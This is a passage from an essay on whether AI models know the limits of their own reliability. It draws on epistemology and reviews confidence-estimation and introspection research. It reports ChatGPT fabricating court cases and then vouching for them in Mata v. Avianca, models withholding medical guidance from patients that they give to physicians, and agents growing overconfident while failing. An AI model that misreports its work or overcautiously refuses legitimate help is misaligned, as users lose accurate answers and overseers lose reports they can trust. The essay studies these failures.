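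In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and groups the indicators of reliability into three types. Technical performance includes error rates, data handling and validation. Scientific practice covers how well the program embodies accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge. The social type covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities. He compares this to a microscope, which users trust because of the laws of optics, the skill of the observers and a scientific community able to reject a bad observation.

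Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that facial measurements leave out.

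A stricter reliabilist could reach that verdict more simply. Durán himself defines reliability as a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a test on 1,850 photographs covers a narrow range. (He also takes the AUROC to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but an AUROC measures how well a program ranks pairs.) Suppose, generously, that the network were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. About 39% of the people in the test set were wanted or convicted, but in a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, the network would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of its accusations would be true. Knowledge of criminology gives a reason to expect such false accusations before anyone tries the program on a town. That makes it evidence about reliability, and it doesn't need to be part of the definition.

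A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark adopted it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of truth, but a hospital could not assume that the system would perform as well there as it had in another country.

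Computational reliabilism does not require the machine to have self-knowledge, but, as Schmidt and Blatt point out, Durán and Formanek want users to be able to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. This goes beyond Goldman's view, on which the child in the garden needs no reasons.

### Norman, Truetemp and the huntress

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he possesses it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, so simple reliabilism counts it as justified. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational because Norman cannot tell where it came from, and from his own point of view its truth is an accident.

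Goldman replied that Norman does have some evidence against his belief. If he really were clairvoyant, he should have noticed by now that odd convictions kept coming to him and turning out true. Since he has noticed nothing like that, he ought to distrust this one. Goldman thus keeps reliabilism but adds a condition that brings back a little self-monitoring: a belief from a reliable process is not justified if the believer had another good way of thinking that would have led him to drop it.

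Norman might have a neighbour who has written down his remarks about the President for ten years, checked them against the newspapers, and found them always right. She may rely on his latest remark, even if BonJour is correct that Norman himself should not believe it. In BonJour's story, Norman is both the source and the person relying on it, so he is the one who must know that the source is reliable. When the neighbour relies on him, she can have that knowledge instead.

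In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked. Lehrer holds that Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has correct information without knowing that it is correct. The surgeon can still use him as a thermometer. It is reasonable to rely on an ordinary thermometer even though it knows nothing, and it is hard to see why adding unexamined beliefs should make the readings worse.

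If the device breaks, Truetemp will go on believing whatever temperature comes into his head. If he knew about the device, he could compare his thoughts with a thermometer after a knock on the skull. Because he doesn't, his safety depends on the surgeon continuing to check him. When someone else holds the knowledge that a source lacks about itself, they must keep looking for faults it cannot detect for as long as it is in use.

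Ernest Sosa accepts both sides' intuitions by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Sosa calls an apt belief animal knowledge, which the chicken-sexer has. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent view of one's own belief and its reliability.

In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa extends the comparison to a huntress who, unlike an archer at a competition, must decide which shots to take. She may hit a distant animal in failing light through skill, but have chosen badly because she was so likely to miss. She may also choose well and miss. In the best performance, she hits because she is skilled, and she shoots because she has rightly judged that her skill is sufficient for the shot. An AI system faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether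 to answer or abstain.

Whether someone else can judge a source's limits for it depends on who has the information about the particular case. A companion who knew a hunter's record at every distance could tell her when to shoot, and she would need no opinion of her own skill. But only she can tell if her hand is trembling or she has lost sight of the animal behind a branch. Similarly, a language model's user may know how often the model is right about tax law, but she has no access to any signs there may be that this particular answer is unreliable. Either the model must pass those signs on or she must get evidence from elsewhere.

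Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies a similar distinction to chatbots and argues that models have only the reliabilist kind of justification. They pass on information without grasping the reasons for it, which people worked out earlier. In Hila's view, humans have a duty to reflect, either by understanding why a claim is true or by continuing to assess the reliability of its source. Hila fears that people will stop doing so as correct answers become easy to get. The argument that the user can supply the missing knowledge would then be much weaker, because fewer users would have that knowledge.

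### What the user has to know

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability should be a property of the whole process that ends in a person's belief, including how she interprets the output. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer may conclude that the object is certainly a door. A developer who knows how the recognition software fails will be more careful. The newcomer's way of forming beliefs may therefore be unreliable and the developer's reliable, even though both see the same output.

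Schmidt and Blatt's main case is a robot that maps radiation for emergency services, developed in the KIARA research project. The map works for radiation from solid objects. It may mislead in a contaminated laboratory, where the source may not be solid, and gamma rays can mask alpha or beta rays. The robot does not need to recognise these situations if the police officer operating it does. She needs training for this. Neither she nor the public can examine the software, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to vouch for both the machine and the training.

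They also argue that the accuracy required for reliability rises with the moral stakes. In a well-known pair of examples, a man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and drives home without depositing a cheque. If a delay would cost him a small fine, many people would say that he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they are inclined to say that he doesn't know and should check. Philosophers dispute whether stakes can affect knowledge, but even someone who thinks that the man's knowledge is the same in both cases can say that he needs better evidence before acting when more depends on it.

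The radiation map suits this approach because it does one job and its main limits fit on a card. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, can do well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a similar one, and no training course could cover every case. The less a user can learn about such limits in advance, the more she needs a signal with each answer of whether it is reliable.

### Limits on knowing one's own limits

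Logically, no such signal could be perfect for a source that makes mistakes. Clara, who wrongly said that 1,001 is prime (call this claim p), also believes that she knows p.

1. Since p is false and nobody can know a falsehood, Clara does not know p.
2. Suppose that she knew this about herself, that is, knew that she does not know p.
3. People believe what they know, so she would believe that she does not know p.
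4. But she already believes that she does know p, so her beliefs would contradict each other.

So if Clara's beliefs are consistent, she cannot know that she is ignorant on this point. Logicians use the term "negative introspection" for the principle that whenever an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. The argument shows that this principle fails for any consistent agent who ever mistakes a false belief for knowledge. More intelligence would help only if it removed all such errors.

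Clara can still learn about her mistakes in general. She may discover that she gets one sum in five wrong, and lower her confidence in all her sums. The two-level system from the earlier example reports 0.98 confidence in 60 answers, of which 1.2 are wrong on average. It can't identify the wrong ones, but its reports are consistent because 0.98 confidence allows for some error. A source can meet a requirement for calibrated confidence, but not a requirement to know each of its errors.

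Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a person can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it. Suppose a woman can judge a tree's height by eye to within 5 feet, and the tree is 47 feet tall. As far as she can tell, it could be as short as 42 feet, so she knows it is over 40. But if it were 42 feet tall, it could be as short as 37 as far as she could tell, and she would not know it was over 40. Because she cannot rule out that the tree is 42 feet tall, she cannot rule out that she doesn't know it is over 40, even though she does know it.

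Williamson's argument uses Mr Magoo, who is looking at a distant tree and knows that his eyesight is not accurate to the inch. He therefore knows that, for any number i, if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall. He also knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. If whoever knows something also knows that he knows it, then Magoo knows that he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, and he can deduce that it is not 1 inch tall either. Repeating this reasoning eventually takes him to the tree's actual height, so he would know that the tree is not that height, which is impossible because it is. Williamson avoids the contradiction by rejecting the assumption that whoever knows something knows that he knows it. Philosophers who want to keep that assumption have to reject another premise, such as the claim that Magoo can extend his knowledge by deduction at every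 step.

If Williamson is right, anyone who trusts a source only when it knows that it knows will reject some sources that do know. This will happen most often near the limit of a source's ability, where there is little margin for error. Requiring a source to have good but fallible evidence of its own reliability avoids this result.

### Commitments that a source cannot keep

Katherine Hawley's *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) gives the strongest reason to think that trustworthiness requires more than being a source that users may rely on. On Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. A trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, both by keeping her word and by declining to give it when she could not keep it. A builder who means well but accepts twice as much work as he can finish is therefore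 untrustworthy.

Declining the right jobs takes some knowledge of one's own competence. So does answering questions, because, according to Hawley, a person who tells someone something commits to speaking truthfully. By this standard Boris does well, since he makes few assertions and nearly all of them are true, while Clara fails although she is sincere and helpful.

An apprentice might keep every commitment without knowing his own competence, because his master gives him only work he can do. His customers are safe as long as the master chooses well. But it seems odd to credit the apprentice with the master's care, and he would start to disappoint people once he worked on his own. Hawley's account therefore supports counting self-knowledge as part of trustworthiness for an independent agent, and supports this more weakly for a supervised one.

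It is doubtful that a machine can have commitments, and Durán and Pozzi survey accounts that define trust in machines less demandingly. One, which they attribute to Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, defines trust as merely relying on a system without monitoring it. Another, from Margit Sutrop, holds that people who seem to trust an AI system are really trusting its designers and developers.

On the first of these accounts, self-knowledge is not part of trust, though it may help a user decide when she can safely stop monitoring the system. On the second, Hawley's requirement applies to the developers, who must know what the system can do because they are the ones making commitments. A company that invites questions on every subject without knowing where its model fails is like the builder with too many jobs.

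### Humility as a condition of trustworthy AI

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) make knowledge of one's limits a strict requirement. They propose three conditions for relying on an AI system's output in high-stakes professional work: the system must communicate the limits of its competence (epistemic humility), let users inspect and challenge its answers, and treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts. A system that fails one condition cannot make up for it by doing very well on another.

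Their case for humility starts from the idea that trustworthy testimony requires competence. Citing Sosa, they say that competence includes a second-order ability to recognise the limits of one's own reliability. But Sosa holds that a person can have knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge, without having reflected on her reliability. In his theory, reflection improves on plain knowledge, and it would take a further argument to show that all justified reliance requires it.

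Karnatak and colleagues imagine a system that users can inspect and challenge, and that respects users' knowledge, but that expresses more confidence than its evidence supports. This overconfidence is clearly a defect, but a system can lack humility without having it. A system that expresses no confidence does not overstate it, and if the system is right 99.9% of the time on the kind of question at hand, a user with moderate stakes has adequate grounds to rely on it. Karnatak and colleagues restrict their framework to settings where open-ended answers shape professional judgement. Requiring humility is far more plausible there, because users seldom have a figure for the system's accuracy.

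Karnatak and colleagues' leading case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers submitted a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. When others questioned whether the decisions existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which confirmed that they were real. The court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm. Karnatak and colleagues find that ChatGPT failed to show humility twice, first when it presented the decisions without a warning and again when it confirmed them.

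It would have helped if the model had said it was unsure, but so would a search of a legal database, which requires no self-knowledge in the model. Some of the remedies that Karnatak and colleagues suggest also require none, such as marking which text the system retrieved and which it generated, and sending users to an authoritative source. The second failure also shows the danger of asking a source to vouch for itself, since the lawyer sought a second opinion from the same unreliable source.

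Anna and Boris also cite MetaMedQA, which tests whether models notice that the correct answer is missing from a list of medical options. High accuracy on standard medical questions did not guarantee success on this test. This is good evidence for their suggestion that accuracy and self-assessment are separate abilities, but scores on this test can't show whether trust requires both.

Marchal and colleagues also require humility, but they put less weight on the source alone. They observe that human experts are credible partly because of peer review, careers that reward truthfulness and penalties for intellectual dishonesty, and they want comparable institutions for AI agents. A scientist with a poor sense of her own limits can still contribute to a trustworthy literature if her colleagues catch her errors. An agent that answers one person in private has no colleagues to do this, so someone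 has to provide another check.

The people a system's humility is meant to protect must also be able to recognise it. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined 40–70% of questions, and users took the refusals as a sign that it wasn't much good. After the collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to read a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was lacking. So much changed at once that the cause is uncertain, and the early users' reaction was reasonable, because a system that can answer only half of their questions is of limited use even if it is honest about the rest.

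A model may also refuse a question it can answer, so a user who takes the refusal for an admission of ignorance would misjudge what the model can do. IatroBench, a medical benchmark that Karnatak and colleagues discuss, presents the same clinical problem either as a patient's question or as a consultation by a physician. The five models compared gave more complete guidance when the question came from a physician. In one example, a model gave a psychiatrist detailed advice on safely reducing a dose but gave a patient with the same problem only a general referral.

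## Where a model's confidence comes from, and whether it is self-knowledge

A model's refusal to answer a question is weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer if it answers the same question for a doctor. Researchers have found several other signs of how likely an answer is to be correct, in what a model computes and in what it writes. Any sign that correlates with correct answers gives a system self-knowledge in a thin sense. It is harder to establish whether an outside observer could predict correctness just as well without the model's help.

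### Six ways to read confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which it computes anyway. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so there is only one wording to consider. Software feeds in the question and its options, reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and takes the largest as the confidence. However, some companies do not release these probabilities, and even when available they can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, measured them on difficult science and trivia questions and found AUROCs between 0.5, which is chance, and 0.75. Models that reasoned before answering tended to put nearly all the probability on one letter, which leaves little variation to separate right answers from wrong ones.

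P(True), a method from 2022, asks a model to judge its own answer. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, such as "Is 1,001 prime?" and "Yes", and asks whether the answer is true or false. The method then reads the probability of the word "True", so the judgement is one word long whatever the length of the answer. In the original experiments, P(True) worked fairly well on a range of tasks, and better when the prompt also showed several of the model's other attempts at the question. But the model checks the answer with the same knowledge that produced it. If it called 1,001 prime because it never tried dividing by 7, it may approve the answer for the same reason.

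P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", comes from the same research. Developers have a model attempt many questions, record how often it succeeds on each, and train it to predict its success from the question alone, without a proposed answer. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint towards the solution, as it should, because the model was then better able to answer. However, the predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

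Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Because the same answer can come in many wordings, a method called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. A second program puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

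Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It gives "Canberra" three times, "It is Canberra" twice, "The city of Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It is Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

The value would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.70, and the extra 0.80 would come only from phrasing. The method works on any model that returns text, but it takes ten times as much computation. It also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, because ten answers of "Sydney" score 0, just as ten answers of "Canberra" do.

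A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, before or after the answer, and adds only a few words of output. But the percentage is generated text like the rest, and it may reflect how people usually talk about their confidence more than anything about this answer. The SimpleQA results described earlier show how far off such percentages can be on short factual questions.

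The last method, a probe, estimates confidence from the model's activations instead of its output. Researchers run the model on thousands of questions, save its activations at some point (often the last word of the question), and label each question by whether the model got it right. They then fit a weight for each activation. For a new question, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Running a probe takes very little compute, but fitting one requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. The probe may also detect only that a question is of a difficult type.

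| Method | Before or after the answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | With the answer | Access to the model's probabilities |
| P(True) | After | Access to probabilities and one more run |
| P(IK) | Before | Labelled questions and further training |
| Semantic entropy | After | Text only, but about ten runs and a program to compare meanings |
| Stated percentage | Either | Text only |
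| Probe | Either | Labelled questions and access to activations |

### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

None of these methods explains what inside a model leads it to answer or decline. Researchers at Anthropic traced part of that mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and worked out how these strengthen or suppress one another. They call a group of features linked in this way a circuit.

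In this circuit, the model declines to answer by default. A user's question activates "can't answer" features, which lead the model to write that it lacks the information. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known answers also become active and suppress the default. The model then answers "basketball" from what it has stored about Jordan. An invented name, Michael Batkin, did not suppress the default, and the model said it did not know who he was. When the researchers tested their account by artificially activating the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin was a chess player.

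The same circuit can produce a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It apparently stored enough information about Karpathy to make his name familiar, but not the titles of his papers. With the default suppressed, the model produced a plausible title.

The circuit therefore responds to how familiar a name is, not to whether the model has the requested fact. Familiar names usually come with stored facts, since a model trained on thousands of mentions of a person has probably stored a good deal about them. But a well-known person's name can be familiar even when the model lacks the requested fact, because that fact is rarely written down. This evidence comes from a few examples in one model, which is now old, and the researchers reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying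 account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Beyond Calibration* reports a pattern in newer models that fits this account. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into gaps in knowledge, failures of reasoning and hallucinated knowledge. The models had stated the highest confidence for the hallucinations, on average 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. But part of this result comes from the definitions, because the annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if the model "confidently generated" false facts, and counted explicit hedging as a sign of a knowledge gap.

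The mechanism that makes a model decline a question may not be connected to the percentage confidence it states when asked. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They measured how often each model declined or hedged and, for its unhedged answers, how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Models that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on the other. With only 14 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but a developer cannot assume that a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy will also decline or hedge when it should.

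### Whether an observer could do as well

A model's confidence might be no more than a guess that draws on nothing particular to the model, and such a guess could still be quite accurate. A teacher who has never met a pupil can predict fairly well which exam questions he will get wrong, because some questions are harder for everyone. Similarly, an observer can judge how familiar a name is by counting how often it appears on the web.

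Philosophers say that someone has privileged access when she has information about herself that an observer of her behaviour could not obtain equally well. The huntress has it if she alone can feel her hand trembling. If a model has no privileged access, a separate program could estimate its reliability as well as the model could, and asking the model would only be more convenient. A user who had such a program would then lose nothing by relying on a model that cannot report its own doubts.

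In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access. They trained a model on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own short answers. For instance, they gave it a list of animals to continue and asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, without letting it write out that answer first. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If those examples contained everything needed for the predictions, an equally capable observer should have predicted the first model just as well.

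The observers predicted a model's behaviour less accurately than the model itself did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o was also right about itself more often (49.4%) than Llama was about GPT-4o (36.6%). More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

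Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

"Looking Inward" suggests that the model predicts a property of its answer by internally computing the answer and then reading off the property. This would explain why the method failed for properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o on a question closer to reliability, whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

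Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than other models can merely because none of them is as similar to it. A nearly identical model would be a fairer observer, so their 21 open models include versions of the same model that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair, they compared the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences, and separately asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. On the 294 pairs where the models did not almost all agree, they found no such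 effect. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task and did not use near-twins as observers. In the grammar test, a model could also answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what grammar books say, without consulting its own probabilities. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that models not trained for the task consult their probabilities when asked about a sentence, but it does not show that training could never teach them to.

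Neither experiment measures correctness. A model may be able to predict its own answer even when that answer is false. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have privileged access to the correctness of their own answers. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some using that model's own activations and others using the activations of a different model given the same question.

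On ordinary test questions, a model's own activations usually predicted whether it would answer correctly only about as well as another model's did. The three main models in the experiment got mostly the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a question that is hard for one is probably hard for another. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions for factual questions, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics. One explanation is that each model stores a different collection of facts, whereas any model that processes a calculation can detect how difficult it is.

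Restricting the test to disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to detect the other model's own chances of success, that signal favors the wrong prediction on these questions. The 5% advantage is therefore evidence that a model's activations contain some information specific to that model about which facts it can recall, but it is a poor guide to how much a user would gain on ordinary questions, where the advantage was small or absent.

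### Using an internal signal

Information that a researcher can extract with a probe helps a user only if it affects what the model does. Ackerman tested for such effects without asking models to describe themselves. He borrowed his approach from animal research, where some experiments let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate performed on earlier questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's number of right answers.

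If a model can judge its own chances of being right, then in a game where it can answer or pass, it should answer the questions it can get right and pass on the rest. It could also decide from features of the question itself, so Ackerman removed the influence of length, topic, rated difficulty and similar features. He then measured how well a model's choice to answer a question correlated with having answered it correctly in an earlier test. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation was often above chance but never above 0.3. When the choices were compared with the model's answer probabilities from the earlier test, the correlation was almost 0.5 for the best model.

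How a question looked often influenced decisions at least as much, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Habits from post-training also interfered. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

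Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. He shows the model a question from an earlier test and tells it that its previous answer, which it cannot see, was wrong. To give a different answer, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. He compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when he told them only that their response had been lost. Many recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best half as much as they should have. For some of them, adding randomness or picking an implausible option could explain the result. Three OpenAI models passed all his checks against such explanations on both sets of questions he could analyse.

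Newer models generally did better at both games. The newest he tested came out in August 2025, so current models may be better still. His results show a real but weak internal signal that competes with cruder influences.

### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

A developer might hope to strengthen this signal by training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model learns from such training. They trained ten open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to predict their accuracy on a question before answering it. The questions were multiple-choice and covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, which was meant to separate knowing a fact from reasoning well.

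Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options, calculated as in semantic entropy, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option.

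If a model answering a question with four options gives one option a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is the same in both cases. If it gives every option 0.25, its accuracy is 0.25 and its consistency is 0. Consistency is therefore high at both extremes of accuracy, and a graph of consistency against accuracy is roughly U-shaped.

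Yax and colleagues added a probe that reads each model's final activations, along with a small set of adjustable parameters inside the model, and trained both until the probe's output came close to the model's measured accuracy. The test questions covered topics that were absent from the training questions. Before training, they had asked the models for a percentage, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated percentage, rather than from the training.

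That average combines two different patterns. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, its confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

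The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems lay between easier and harder types that the model had practised, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed their consistency on every test. Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency rather than its accuracy (correlation 0.49).

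They compare following consistency to a first-person view, in which the model reads a property of its own state, and following accuracy to a third-person view, in which it learns its record on familiar topics much as an observer would. Following consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects, while following accuracy appeared later and did not carry over. When they moved the probe to the middle of the model, it still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy.

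Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy in a competent model, because most of its consistent answers are right. But it cannot reveal an error the model makes every time, such as a common mistake absorbed from its training text. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 in 75 out of 100 four-option questions, and this option is correct in 60 of them and wrong in 15. Consistency is the same for all 75, so a developer recalibrating the model's confidence can only assign each question the group's average accuracy, which is about 0.78. If the system answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9, it must abstain on all 75, including the 60 it nearly always gets right.

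These findings complicate the case for asking a model how confident it is. Its trained confidence comes partly from knowledge of its past record, which could expose firm errors, but an observer could keep that record too. The part that comes from the model's own state misses those errors. Even this part is not strictly exclusive to the model, since anyone can estimate its consistency by asking the same question repeatedly. The model's advantage is that it can give the estimate in one step, before it answers.

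Yax and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for people, citing a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen reflected the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy. The results from Yax and colleagues may not extend to larger models or to models that reason before answering, since a chain of thought can reveal a contradiction that a single step would miss. The trained versions could also no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to run them alongside the original model.

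### Predicting success at a task

A model working as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions, needs to estimate its chance of success before it begins, because a failed attempt can waste time and money. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at this, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

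Barkan and colleagues then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a successful program and costing $1 for a failed one. At these stakes, a model should accept whenever it is more likely to succeed than to fail. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

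GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It had mainly become more cautious. It had barely improved at telling which tasks it could do, and the percentages it stated fell only a little.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so their losses came from overestimating those chances. But Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering when their stated confidence was far below the threshold. Several differences between the tests might explain this apparent conflict. Barkan and colleagues gave the models a plain choice about contracts at even stakes, and the models saw what earlier failures had cost them. Wang and colleagues only told the models the penalty for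 a wrong answer, which was sometimes 100 times the value of a right one.

In a final experiment, ten models tried to repair faults in real software, using up to 70 actions per task, and estimated their chance of success after each action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Models that used a chain of thought forecast no better than the others. An operator who reads rising confidence as a sign of progress could therefore let a failing agent continue too long.

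The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results for models from 2026 are less uniform. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to match three answers to the ages of their authors. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76% of the time with an average confidence of 87%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 64% nearly matched its accuracy of 63%, although this does not show that it was more confident when it was right. The other three models did about as well as chance while reporting average confidence between 73% and 88%. A three-item test can't rank these models in general, but it shows that overconfidence is no longer universal.

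*Beyond Calibration* tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more broadly, and finds that working through a problem does not always improve a model's judgement of its answer. On logic puzzles, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 before answering to 0.70 afterwards, and its calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Writing out an argument may have made a wrong conclusion look better supported. The experiment also limited each output to 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short.

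The same experiment also tested both models in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed calibration only slightly. Native speakers also wrote 201 new questions about local events, based on Marathi news reports. On these, the AUROC of the confidence stated before answering was 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, barely better than chance. Calibration error was 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for Claude, compared with 0.20 and 0.07 on English trivia questions. The local questions differed from the translated ones in other ways too, so their subject matter may not be the only cause. Still, someone in Nashik who asked about tree felling in her city would learn almost nothing from either model's advance estimate of whether it could answer.

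## Why models guess, and how training can teach them to admit ignorance

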